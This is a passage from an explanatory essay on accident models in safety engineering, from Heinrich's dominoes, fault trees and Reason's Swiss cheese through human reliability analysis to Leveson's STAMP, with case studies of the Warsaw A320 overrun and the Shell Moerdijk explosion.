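# Accident models in engineering safety and whether they apply to autonomous systems

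## What is an accident model, and what did the older ones assume?

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. It determines what investigators look for after an accident and what designers guard against. For example, an investigator who thinks accidents start with careless workers will interview the worker, while one who thinks they start with broken parts will send the wreckage to a laboratory. Thomas (2024) argues in *STPA Introduction*, an MIT tutorial, that an accident model also constrains the analysis methods built on it.

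The earliest accident models date from the 1930s and deal with factories. Missile engineers added the fault tree in the early 1960s, and around 1990 a psychologist compared defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Since the early 2000s, some safety researchers have argued that none of these models suits a system run by software, and they have proposed replacements. The best known is STAMP, which traces losses to inadequate control. The dispute has become more pressing now that software drives cars and AI agents do work that nobody watches step by step.

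A loss is an outcome that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as death, injury, damage or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when surrounding conditions are unfavourable. Thomas (2018), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, gives the example of a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from the vehicles around it. A driver can tailgate for an hour and arrive unharmed. The hazard is present for the whole hour, but it leads to a loss only if something else happens too, such as the car in front braking hard. Designers work on hazards because they can influence the gap between two cars much more than they can influence the other driver.

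A component failure occurs when a part, or a person treated as a part, does not do what its specification requires. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from losses and is a property of the whole system. Reliability and safety are easy to confuse because they often go together, but a car that fails to start in a garage is unreliable and still safe.

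The opposite case causes more trouble. In Thomas's reconstruction of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, the legs unfolded during the descent as planned. The sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration, which stayed within the design limits, and sent the computer a brief signal. As specified, the computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines. The lander fell and hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour, a crash that better sensors of the same kind would not have prevented.

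### Heinrich's dominoes

H. W. Heinrich was an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company. For his book *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he reviewed 75,000 cases of injury and illness, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. He came to see an injury as the end of a fixed sequence in which each step sets off the next, like dominoes in a row. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) lists the five steps: ancestry and social environment, a fault of the worker, an unsafe act together with a mechanical or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury.

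In the domino model, removing one domino stops the later ones from falling. Heinrich chose to remove the middle one, which represented unsafe acts and physical hazards, though in practice he mostly meant the acts. He attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts of persons and 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and he called the remaining 2% unpreventable. He also advised investigators to stop at the "first proximate and most easily prevented cause", which by his figures would be a worker's unsafe act in nearly nine out of ten accidents.

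Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, looked for the research behind these percentages but could not find it. Even Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of the book, had only the earlier editions to work from, so nobody can check how Heinrich sorted his cases. Manuele also cites a study of 91,773 cases reported in Pennsylvania in 1953, in which hazardous conditions contributed to 92% of the nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts to 93%. Both figures can be true because most accidents have several causes. Heinrich's percentages add up to 100, which means that he assigned each accident only one cause.

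Manuele prefers a rule associated with the quality engineer W. Edwards Deming, that 85% of problems lie in the system and 15% with the worker, and says his reading of more than 1,700 incident reports supports a similar split. Neither split is very reliable as a measurement, because the result depends mostly on where the investigator stops asking why, and the investigator's accident model determines that stopping point.

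### Fault trees

A fault tree breaks one unwanted event into the events that could produce it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method to analyse the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and works downwards, using gates to show how lower events combine to cause the one above. The two main kinds are the OR gate, where any one of the lower events is enough, and the AND gate, where all of them have to happen.

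Take a chemical tank with two automatic shut-off channels, either of which can stop the inflow when the tank is full. The top event is that the tank overflows after an operator forgets to close the inlet. That takes a failure of channel A AND a failure of channel B. Each channel fails if its level sensor fails OR its valve sticks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a sensor fails on 1 demand in 100 and a valve on 2 in 100. Then:

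- One channel fails (OR): 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 0.0298, about 1 demand in 34.
- Both channels fail (AND): 0.0298 × 0.0298 = 0.00089, about 1 demand in 1,126.

If operators forget the inlet ten times a year, the tank should overflow about once in 113 years.

The multiplication in the second line is valid only if the two channels fail independently. Suppose one tenth of each channel's failure probability comes from a cause that disables both together, such as a technician calibrating both sensors against the same faulty gauge. This shared part, 0.00298, goes to the top of the tree without being squared. The independent remainder is 0.02682 for each channel, which gives 0.00072 when squared. The total is about 0.0037, four times the first answer, and the overflow is expected once in 27 years.

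If the owner adds a third channel and the channels fail independently, the probability drops to 0.000026, or one overflow in nearly 3,800 years. If the same technician maintains all three sensors, the probability barely drops, to about 0.0030, or one overflow in 33 years. The independence assumption now makes the tank look more than a hundred times safer than it is.

Competent analysts know this and add shared causes to their trees when they spot them. The remedies that a tree suggests are more reliable parts, more redundancy and, for analysts who take shared causes seriously, channels that differ from each other. A deeper limit is what counts as an event. In Thomas's description of the chain-of-failure model behind such trees, an event is a deviation from specified behaviour that either happens or does not, and its effects run in one direction. The model leaves out feedback loops and the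 beliefs on which a person acted, and behaviour that the designers intended cannot appear as a cause.

### Swiss cheese

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, turned attention to the organisation around the worker. He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of cheese, one behind the other. Each slice has holes that open, close and move over time. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through.

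Holes are made by active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot's navigation error. Latent conditions are weaknesses that other people built into the system earlier, sometimes many years before. Manuele quotes Reason's 1997 list of these, which includes poor design, gaps in supervision, unworkable procedures and "clumsy automation". Reason traced latent conditions to decisions by governments, regulators, manufacturers and managers.

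One of Manuele's cases shows the difference. A plant had an ageing alarm for a colourless, odourless toxic gas. An auditor recommended replacing it, but management declined and then cut the maintenance staff by a third. The rules told employees to test for gas before entering the enclosed area, but supervisors let them skip the test. When the detector and the alarm both failed, an employee walked in without testing and died. An investigator using Heinrich's rule would stop at the skipped test, while one using Reason's model would go on to examine the supervision, the staffing cut and the rejected recommendation. The remedy would then be to fix those problems and add layers of defence where there are too few.

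The model gives no procedure for finding holes before an accident, and after one it is too easy to call any earlier decision a latent condition. The picture of separate slices with randomly placed holes also implies that defences fail independently, the same assumption that spoiled the tank calculation. In the gas case, management tolerated risk to save money, which weakened the alarm, its upkeep and the discipline of testing, so the holes were more likely to line up than if they had been independent.

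### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 carrying 64 passengers and six crew from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. A passenger and the instructor captain in the right-hand seat died. The facts below come from the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), which records that the aircraft was serviceable and correctly loaded.

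A storm front was crossing the airfield. The tower had passed on a report of windshear, an abrupt change of wind along the flight path, and the crew added speed, which Lufthansa's manual allowed up to a limit of 20 knots. The aircraft touched down with a tailwind of 18 knots, above its operating limit of 10, although the tower's out-of-date wind figures had implied a light headwind. At 50 feet its speed was 158.8 knots, nearly 29 above the manual's reference speed of 130 for its weight.

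The pilot held a slight bank to the right against the crosswind, so the right main wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left main gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

Those nine seconds mattered because of how the software determined whether the aircraft was on the ground. Ground spoilers are wing panels that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. They would extend if each main gear leg carried at least 6,300 kilograms, enough to compress its shock absorber, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards, could deploy only under the first condition. Such checks are needed to keep a reverser from deploying in flight. The crew could not override them.

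Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, modelled the landing and estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still supporting 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both landing gear legs took 12.6 tonnes. The wheel-speed condition was not met either, because in his view the tyres were sliding on a film of water and never spun up.

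When the left landing gear finally registered as on the ground, 1,275 metres of runway remained. The spoilers were fully out two seconds later, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that. The wheel brakes took about four seconds to start working. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire.

Heinrich would have explained the accident much as the first sentence of the commission's verdict does, which names the "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew" as the cause. There is a real case for this view, since the cockpit instruments displayed the tailwind, the crew talked about the changing wind, and the commission judged that they could still have abandoned the landing. But the extra speed came in large part from the company's manual, whose landing-distance tables contained no correction for it, and the touch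 of the right wheels gave the crew the false impression that both sides were down. The commission added that the aircraft's design and the gaps in the manual had affected what the crew did. Retraining these pilots would have left the design and the manual unchanged for later crews.

A fault tree for "spoilers and reversers do not deploy on landing" would contain failed sensors, failed computers and jammed actuators, but the report records no such failure. An analyst could have added "one leg not compressed after touchdown", but only after thinking of it, and the method offers little help with that. It may even have misled the analyst. Requiring both legs to be compressed lowers the calculated risk of a reverser opening in flight, because two false signals have to coincide (an AND gate). But the same requirement exposes the aircraft to having no reverse thrust on the ground, even with every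 part working, because one uncompressed leg is enough to prevent deployment (an OR gate).

Thomas uses Warsaw as a textbook example of an accident without component failure, which is right about the braking logic but oversimplifies the flight as a whole. Three of the four main tyres were badly worn, and landing with a tailwind well over the limit was also a failure if a pilot counts as a component.

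Reason's model accounts for more of the factors than the others do. The thin manual, the late wind data, the worn tyres and the embankment missing from the official airport information all look like latent conditions, and the decision to continue looks like an active failure. The braking logic fits badly because it was a defence that worked as intended and, in doing so, delayed the defence against an overrun. Someone using the model would naturally add another layer of defence, but another interlock could have made the delay longer.

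Leyman's calculations also give reason not to search for a single true cause. In his model the aircraft needed 3,160 metres from the runway threshold to stop, and he put the available length at 2,830. It would have stopped in 2,745 metres without the braking delay, or in 2,700 with the delay but with its speed reduced to 20 knots above the reference value. He had past connections with Airbus and describes some of his inputs as guesses, so the exact margins are uncertain, but his conclusion that it is "not profitable to try to isolate a single item" does not depend on them. The commission asked for corrected landing distances in the manual and for a study of an emergency override. According to Thomas, Airbus later lowered the load threshold from 6.3 tons to 2. This changed what the software accepted as evidence of being on the ground, without making any part more reliable.

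### Levels of driving automation

At Warsaw, a program judged whether the aircraft had landed, and the pilots did the rest. Programs now do much more in cars, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades this automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when needed. An automated driving system, here meaning Level 4, does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular district of a city, without needing a driver to take over. Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle, such as a way round a blocked lane, without driving it.

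## How did engineers come to classify and calculate human error?

Heinrich attributed most accidents to unsafe acts, but he had no theory of why a trained and willing worker commits one. Psychologists later proposed theories, and reliability engineers assigned probabilities to errors so that fault trees could include operators alongside pumps and valves. Much of this work came out of nuclear power, where operators may have to respond correctly to a situation they have met only in training.

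*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) works through a case that can illustrate all of these schemes. A small leak opens in a reactor's cooling circuit, and the operators follow a written emergency procedure. They watch the coolant's pressure and temperature and check both against a curve. They throttle the valves that feed in emergency water, start cooling the plant down, and operate another set of valves when the water in the supply tank falls to six feet.

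### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory, where he designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). He distinguished three levels of behaviour:

- **Skill-based** behaviour is practised movement without conscious control. The operator turns a valve switch while his eyes follow a needle.
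- **Rule-based** behaviour applies a stored rule to a situation that the person recognises. The tank has reached six feet, so the operator moves the valves that the procedure lists.
- **Knowledge-based** behaviour begins when no rule fits. The operator has to set a goal, reason from what he knows of the plant, and try out a plan in his head before acting on it.

*Rasmussen*, Johnson's lecture notes on the scheme, lists different sources of error at each level: ordinary variation in performance at the skill level, misjudged situations and wrongly recalled rules at the rule level, and incomplete knowledge or too much work at the knowledge level.

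The same instrument can serve all three, as Rasmussen illustrated with a flow meter. An operator who holds the needle on a mark treats the reading as a continuous signal. If he adjusts the flow when the meter reaches a certain reading, he treats that reading as a sign that triggers a rule. If the meter shows flow through a closed valve even after he has recalibrated the meter, he has to think about what the reading means, and he may conclude that there is a leak.

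At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators did not recognise a leak. One of them, Frederick, later told Congress that he had taken a high water level in one vessel to mean that the system held too much water. He had interpreted the gauge using an emergency procedure that the designers had written for the accidents they expected. His colleague Faust said that the crew kept trying to work out which procedure applied. Nobody had written one for what was happening, so the crew needed to reason about the plant instead of looking for a rule.

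### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

James Reason, who drew the Swiss cheese picture, built his model of error on Rasmussen's levels. Suppose an emergency water valve is in the wrong position twenty minutes into the leak. Under Reason's classification, it could have ended up there in four ways.

If the operator meant to turn the correct switch but grasped the one next to it, which looks the same, he made a slip, a failure of attention. If a telephone call interrupted him and he forgot the step, he had a lapse, a failure of memory. If he turned the switch he meant to turn because he wrongly believed that the system was too full, he made a mistake, which means that he carried out his plan but the plan was wrong. If he knew that the procedure required a step and left it out on purpose, he committed a violation.

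Slips and lapses occur in skill-based behaviour. Mistakes occur at the other two levels, when a person applies a sound rule to the wrong situation or reasons badly where no rule exists. People who commit violations seldom intend harm. Bell and Swain exclude sabotage from their analysis and assume that staff who depart from a procedure think their own way is safer or more efficient, or think a step is unnecessary.

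The distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. Retraining does little for an operator who already knows which switch he wants, but rearranging the panel can help a good deal. In the tables that Bell and Swain use, the chance of picking the wrong switch is 3 in 1,000 when similar switches are side by side and distinguished only by labels, and 1 in 1,000 when they are grouped by function. Boxes to tick off help prevent lapses. The remedy for mistakes is clearer displays or practice in diagnosis. When operators habitually violate a rule, managers should ask whether it is workable.

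The weakness of these classes is that they depend on what the person intended, which the position of a valve does not show. Investigators have to infer it from interviews, recordings and logs, sometimes after the person has died.

### HFACS

Reason's picture of slices and holes did not tell an investigator what to count as a hole. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, set out to fill that gap. They started from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, refined their categories with data from other services and from civil aviation, and arrived at a coding scheme, HFACS, with four levels:

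- **Unsafe acts**: skill-based, decision and perceptual errors, and routine and exceptional violations.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts**: the crew's mental and physical state, their limitations, how well they coordinated, and whether they arrived fit for duty.
- **Unsafe supervision**: inadequate supervision, badly planned operations, failure to correct a known problem, and violations by the supervisors themselves.
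- **Organisational influences**: the handling of money, staff and equipment, the climate of the organisation, and the way it runs its daily operations.

Shappell and Wiegmann class both slips and lapses as skill-based errors, and most of Reason's mistakes as decision errors. They also divide violations into two kinds. One is the routine violation, which those in charge tolerate, such as driving at 64 miles an hour in a 55 zone where the police never stop anyone for it. When a coder finds a routine violation, Shappell and Wiegmann want the investigator to look up the chain of command for the people who are not enforcing the rule.

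The scheme comes from aviation, but it would also fit the reactor leak. An operator forgets to start the cooldown (skill-based error). He is exhausted at the end of a double shift (adverse mental state). His supervisor scheduled the double shift (planned inappropriate operations) after the company cut the number of operators (resource management). This one accident gets four codes. With many accidents coded this way, a safety office can count how often each category occurs and see whether, for example, coordination failures become rarer after a new training course. By 2000, analysts had applied HFACS to about 1,000 military aviation accidents.

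The counts can only be as accurate as the investigations they are based on. In January 1982 an airliner took off from Washington in icing conditions without enough thrust and crashed into the Potomac. The captain had repeatedly dismissed his first officer's remarks about the engine instruments. Shappell and Wiegmann suggest that the way the airline paired its crews may have been equally responsible, but acknowledge that the accident report did not specifically address this. An analyst who codes such a report will find many unsafe acts and little unsafe supervision, regardless of what happened at the airline.

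The top level of HFACS is also the organisation that operates the aircraft. In the Warsaw accident, HFACS could classify the crew's errors and the gaps in the manual, but it could classify the braking logic only awkwardly, as unsuitable equipment that the airline had bought.

### THERP

Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, were trying to calculate human error while psychologists were classifying it. Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, extended a colleague's work on mistakes in industrial production to estimate how much human error degrades a whole system of people and machines. The approach had become the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) by the time of Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), which is devoted to it.

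A THERP analyst first visits the plant, talks through the procedure with operators and breaks it into steps. The analyst then draws a tree in which each step branches left for success and right for error, and assigns each error a nominal human error probability. This is the estimated chance of that error when experienced staff do the task under ordinary conditions. For the reactor leak, Bell and Swain use 0.01 for skipping a step in a long procedure with no boxes to tick, 0.006 for misreading a chart recorder and 0.001 for misreading a digital display.

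The next step is to adjust for performance shaping factors, which are features of the person, the task and the surroundings that make errors more or less likely. Operators handling an emergency are under moderately high stress, which doubles the probability of error for step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five for tasks that require continuous monitoring or decisions. Hot and awkward protective clothing doubles it again. Together, the two doublings raise the probability that an operator forgets a valve elsewhere in the plant from 0.01 to 0.04.

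The third correction is for dependence. Suppose that one operator may skip a step and a second operator is there to notice. If each errs once in a hundred times, and the errors are independent, both will miss the step once in ten thousand times. But the two trained together, look at the same displays and trust each other, so the second is more likely to miss what the first has missed. THERP has five levels of dependence, and for each one an equation gives the probability of the second error once the first has occurred. With N as the nominal probability of the second error:

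| Dependence | Probability of second error, given the first | At N = 0.01 | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

At moderate dependence the joint error is about fifteen times as likely as the independent calculation suggests, and at high dependence about fifty times.

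The equations have a simple interpretation. The one for high dependence can be rewritten as ½ + ½N, which means that the second operator automatically repeats the first one's error half the time and errs at his own rate, N, the other half. He automatically repeats the error one time in seven at moderate dependence and one time in twenty at low dependence. At high dependence, therefore, a second person can catch at most half of the first one's errors, however careful he is when working alone. The shared gauge similarly limited how much a second shut-off channel could protect the tank.

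The fractions depend on the level of dependence, which the analyst chooses by judgement. Yang and Park set out to revise the equations in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also developed a newer dependence model, in which analysts trace how the failure of one action changes the circumstances of the next.

In the leak example, one of the two operators left in the control room spends most of his time on the telephone, guiding a junior colleague who is moving valves by hand. Bell and Swain judge that he would catch about half of the other operator's errors, so they assume high dependence. The chance of skipping the monitoring step starts at 0.01, doubles to 0.02 under stress, and falls to 0.0102 when his checking is included. Any one of nine such errors could defeat the response, and together they give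 a failure probability of 0.082, or about 1 in 12. Assuming full independence instead would reduce this by a factor of seventeen, to about 0.005, or 1 in 200.

The inputs are also uncertain. Bell and Swain admit to a "dearth of actuarial data" on human error. Most of the values are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and the uncertainty bounds come from judgement rather than statistics. A nominal value of 0.01 typically stands for a range from about 0.003 to 0.03.

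### "Human error" as a verdict

The human factors researchers Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel have criticised the category of "human error", which all these schemes take for granted. They argue that it is a judgement people make about an action after learning how things turned out. People making that judgement are subject to hindsight bias, the tendency, once they know an outcome, to see it as more foreseeable than it was.

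In their leak example, Bell and Swain assume that ten alarms are sounding when the tank runs low, and that the operator has a 5% chance of failing to respond to any particular one. An investigator who arrives after an accident knows which alarm mattered, so missing it looks inexcusable, but the operator didn't know that at the time.

Hollnagel adds that successful and failed work come from the same source. People constantly adjust procedures, take shortcuts and fill gaps, which is mostly why the work gets done. A departure from procedure is praised as experience when it saves the plant, but the same action is called a violation when it turns out badly. Dekker concludes that investigators who find an error should ask why the action made sense to the person at the time. At Three Mile Island, for example, an investigator who finds that the operators misread the gauge should ask why their reading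 seemed right. The answer involves the procedure, the training and an instrument that gave only indirect evidence of how much water the system held.

The people who classify errors accept part of this criticism. Shappell and Wiegmann compare blaming an accident on aircrew error to telling patients that they are "sick" without looking for the disease. Yet their categories include inadequate supervision and mismanagement, and applying these labels also means comparing what people did with what they should have done. Coding the supervisor's errors as well as the pilot's spreads the blame, but the coder still judges both people knowing how the flight ended.

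The criticism is weaker against forecasts than against investigations. If a written procedure tells the operator to start the cooldown and he does not, anyone can establish, before knowing the outcome, that he omitted a step. The criticism is strongest for diagnosis, where nobody has written down the right answer in advance. This is also where THERP is weakest. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the tabulated values concern rule-based actions and that there is relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision. They also remove the throttling of the emergency water from the leak calculation and treat it separately because of Three Mile Island, where the operators had cut back that flow.

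### Why engineers still want the numbers

The usual reply is that designers and regulators have to decide things before any accident has happened. Suppose a plant can replace the chart recorder for coolant pressure with a digital meter, redraw the pressure and temperature curve so that it is easier to read, or do both. With the low-tank alarm now included as a reminder, Bell and Swain calculate these chances that the operators respond successfully:

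- No change: 92.7%.
- Digital meter only: 94.0%.
- Clearer curve only: 94.5%.
- Both changes: 95.8%.

Both changes together cut the failure probability from about 7.3% to 4.2%. Redrawing the graph reduces it slightly more than buying a new meter. The ranking of the four options is likely to be more reliable than the percentages, since much of the uncertainty affects all four alike. This kind of calculation leads engineers to improve the graph without blaming anyone.

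Licensing is another reason to calculate human error, because a regulator who wants to know how often a reactor will suffer serious damage has to include a number for the operators' performance. Leaving the operators out amounts to assuming that they never fail, or that they never help. The NRC gives its risk analysts a step-by-step guide to a simpler method, SPAR-H. Analysts decide whether a task involves diagnosis or action, rate the performance shaping factors, calculate a probability and then correct it for dependence. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive commissioned *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) so that its staff could keep up with the field.

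Analysts also set a minimum for the joint probability of several errors, because multiplying small probabilities soon makes a crew look implausibly reliable. This is a sensible precaution, but by taking it analysts concede that the method does not capture everything that makes people fail together. The two camps do at least read each other's work. Recent NRC course slides on human reliability recommend Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* and a collection that Hollnagel and Woods edited with Nancy Leveson.

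The numbers are useful for comparing designs and finding the steps that matter most. They are much less reliable for predicting how often a crew will fail, especially in an accident the designers did not foresee.

### Where the 80% comes from

Shappell and Wiegmann describe the share of accidents involving human error in three ways within one paper. In the abstract, they write that human error is "implicated" in 70 to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents. In the introduction, they attribute 70 to 80% to it "at least in part". Later they link the unsafe acts of pilots directly to nearly 80%. For the estimate, they cite their own earlier study of US naval aviation.

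The phrase "at least in part" changes the meaning a great deal. If an accident counts whenever a person contributed, then bad design may also have contributed to 80% of the same accidents. The Pennsylvania injury figures that Manuele cites against Heinrich overlap in this way. The result also depends on which people are counted, since tallies of pilot error leave out the person who designed a bad switch.

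The share of accidents attributed to human error also depends on which accidents are counted. Analysts found pilot error in about 38% of 329 major airline crashes, 74% of 1,627 crashes of commuter aircraft and air taxis, and 85% of 27,935 crashes in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. The pooled figure is about 84%, more than double the airline figure, because general aviation accounts for more than nine in ten of the crashes.

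Even when accidents are counted carefully, the share involving human error can rise without crews making more errors. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents a year, 60 from mechanical failure alone and 40 involving a crew's error. If engineers then build better aircraft and reduce the mechanical accidents to 10, the share involving human error rises from 40% to 80%.

Accident files include flights on which a crew failed but leave out those on which a crew noticed a fault and landed safely. A machine that replaced the crew would have to avoid the crew's errors and also handle the faults that crews now catch. Attributing 80% of accidents to human error therefore does not mean that removing the people would prevent 80% of accidents.

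## What does it mean to say that an accident is a failure of control?

Operators who make errors are usually trying to control something, using instruments, instructions and training that other people gave them. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who came to safety from computer science, built an accident model on this idea. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalls that an aircraft company called in her first week as a university teacher to ask about the safety of torpedo software, a subject she knew nothing about. She then spent twenty years watching engineers apply fault trees and similar methods to software with little success. She concluded that these methods assume accidents come from failing components, and that this assumption no longer holds for modern systems.

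Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) proposes STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In this model, accidents happen when a system's controls do not adequately handle component failures, outside disturbances or harmful interactions between components. To prevent accidents, engineers have to identify the safety constraints, which are the limits on behaviour that must hold to avoid a hazard, and make sure something enforces them.

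### Safety as a property of the whole

Engineers usually analyze a complex system by taking it apart, studying each part and adding up the results. This works well for finding the weight of an aircraft. Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out that it works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if there is no feedback or other indirect influence between them.

One example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferry's motion triggered the device, so the rental cars could not drive off at the other end, and the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries both worked, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

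Systems theorists call a property emergent if it arises from how a system's parts interact. Leveson argues that safety is emergent, so it makes no sense to call a valve safe without saying which plant it is in. The constraints that keep a system safe therefore often concern relations between its parts.

An accident at a chemical reactor in England shows what this means for software. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all its settings unchanged and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a low flow, as specified. The reactor overheated and discharged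 its contents into the air.

A more reliable computer would have done the same thing. The program lacked the constraint that cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst flows. To meet it, the program would have had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, so that a freeze between the two steps would leave the reactor with water and no catalyst. Leveson says that most accidents involving software are of this kind. She calls the boxes labelled "Software Fails" in many fault trees useless and misleading, because software is a design considered apart from any physical machine, and she doubts that it makes sense to say a design fails.

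### Inside a control loop

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops, each with six parts. The table applies them to the English reactor and to a government safety agency, because Leveson uses the same loop for organisations.

| Part | Chemical reactor | Safety agency |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Computer | Agency officials |
| Control algorithm | Programmed rules for the valves | Policies on inspection and enforcement |
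| Process model | Stored values for flows, temperatures and faults | What officials take the state of a plant to be |
| Actuator | Valves | Permits, orders and fines |
| Controlled process | Chemical reaction | The company's running of the plant |
| Sensor | Instruments in the plant | Inspections and incident reports |

The sensor measures the process, and the measurement updates the process model. The control algorithm uses the process model to choose a control action, which the actuator carries out. The process changes, and the sensor measures it again.

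A controller acts on its process model, so if the model is wrong, it can follow a sound rule and still do something dangerous. The model may be wrong from the start, through poor training or a mistake in the software's requirements. It may also become wrong later because feedback is missing, false or late. Delay is a particular problem in slow processes. Someone who heats a large vessel and sees no change may add more heat, and the effects of the first and second heating may then arrive together.

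A person who supervises an automated controller needs a model of the process and a model of the automation. When several controllers share a process, their models must also agree. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. A surveillance officer thought she was responsible for tracking aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north thought the officer was tracking aircraft there too, so neither was neglecting a task they believed was theirs.

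### Four conditions for control

Leveson takes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby four conditions that a controller has to meet. A loss can follow when any of them is missing:

- **A goal.** The computer in the English reactor had no goal of keeping cooling water flowing alongside the catalyst, so it obeyed its instructions while the reactor overheated.
- **The power to act.** When a lithium-ion battery malfunctioned on an airliner in 2013, a system was supposed to open valves and clear the smoke. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves stayed where they were.
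- **A model of the process.** Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a pilot typed R into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo, which his chart labelled R. In the computer, R meant a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed.
- **A way to observe the process.** At Three Mile Island, an indicator told the operators what electrical command a valve had received. It did not tell them whether the valve had moved.

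Accidents rarely involve only one of these. At Cali, the cockpit display also left out beacons behind the aircraft, so the crew could not see that they had already passed the one they were looking for.

### From the legislature to the valve

Control loops form a hierarchy, which Leveson calls the safety control structure. In her American example, Congress passes laws and funds regulators, who issue standards to companies. Company managers set policy and allocate money, operations managers turn the policy into procedures, and operators follow those procedures when commanding the automated controllers that move the valves. Information flows back up through measurements, maintenance logs, incident reports, audits and hearings. A second hierarchy covers the design and manufacture of the system. The designers have to tell the operators which conditions they assumed, and the operators have to tell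 the designers what happens in use.

Control in this sense covers more than giving orders. It includes a rubber seal that holds back hot gas, a training course, and a shared habit of reporting problems.

Controls can become inadequate without anyone changing them. Doctors originally programmed heart pacemakers for adults who lay quietly in a surgery, and engineers assumed this in their hazard analysis. When doctors began to give pacemakers to children, the assumption was no longer true and the analysis needed revisiting. Feedback about such changes is meant to travel up the control structure, but it often arrives late. A new standard can take years to write, by which time the technology has changed.

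### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

Shell's plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands makes chemicals used in plastics. On 3 June 2014 the staff were restarting one unit after a short stop to replace its catalyst. They had to soak the new catalyst pellets in liquid ethylbenzene and then warm up the unit. Shortly before 22:49 a reactor exploded, and a separation vessel exploded twenty seconds later. The blast threw pieces of the reactor 250 metres and injured two people working nearby.

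Investigators can apply STAMP to such an event with CAST, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. They identify the hazards and safety constraints and draw the control structure as it was at the time. They begin with the physical equipment and work upwards through the controllers, recording each one's responsibilities and unsafe control actions. A control action is unsafe if giving it, withholding it, mistiming it, stopping it too soon or continuing it too long led to a hazard in that context. Investigators then look for the reasons for these unsafe actions in the controller's process model and circumstances. They also examine coordination, safety culture and changes over time before making recommendations.

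Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* applies these steps to an explosion, for an EU benchmarking exercise. Analysts also applied three other methods to the explosion, according to the Joint Research Centre (2018), the European Commission's research service. Leveson worked mainly from the Dutch Safety Board's accident report, so she had to infer parts of Shell's control structure.

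The equipment wets the pellets evenly only if ethylbenzene and nitrogen gas pass through a distribution plate in the right proportions. The nitrogen flow that night was 240 kilograms an hour. The designers had specified 475, and Shell calculated after the accident that the plate needs about 1,700. The ethylbenzene flow was also unstable, and some pellets stayed dry. Ethylbenzene reacted with these pellets, and there was too little liquid to carry the heat away. The dry zones became hotter until further reactions released gas.

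At 22:16 the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit. A protection system closed the outlet to the flare, the stack where the plant burns waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. Later the pressure jumped from 7 bar to more than 93 within about two minutes. The designers had sized the relief valves for a different fault, and they could not release gas that fast.

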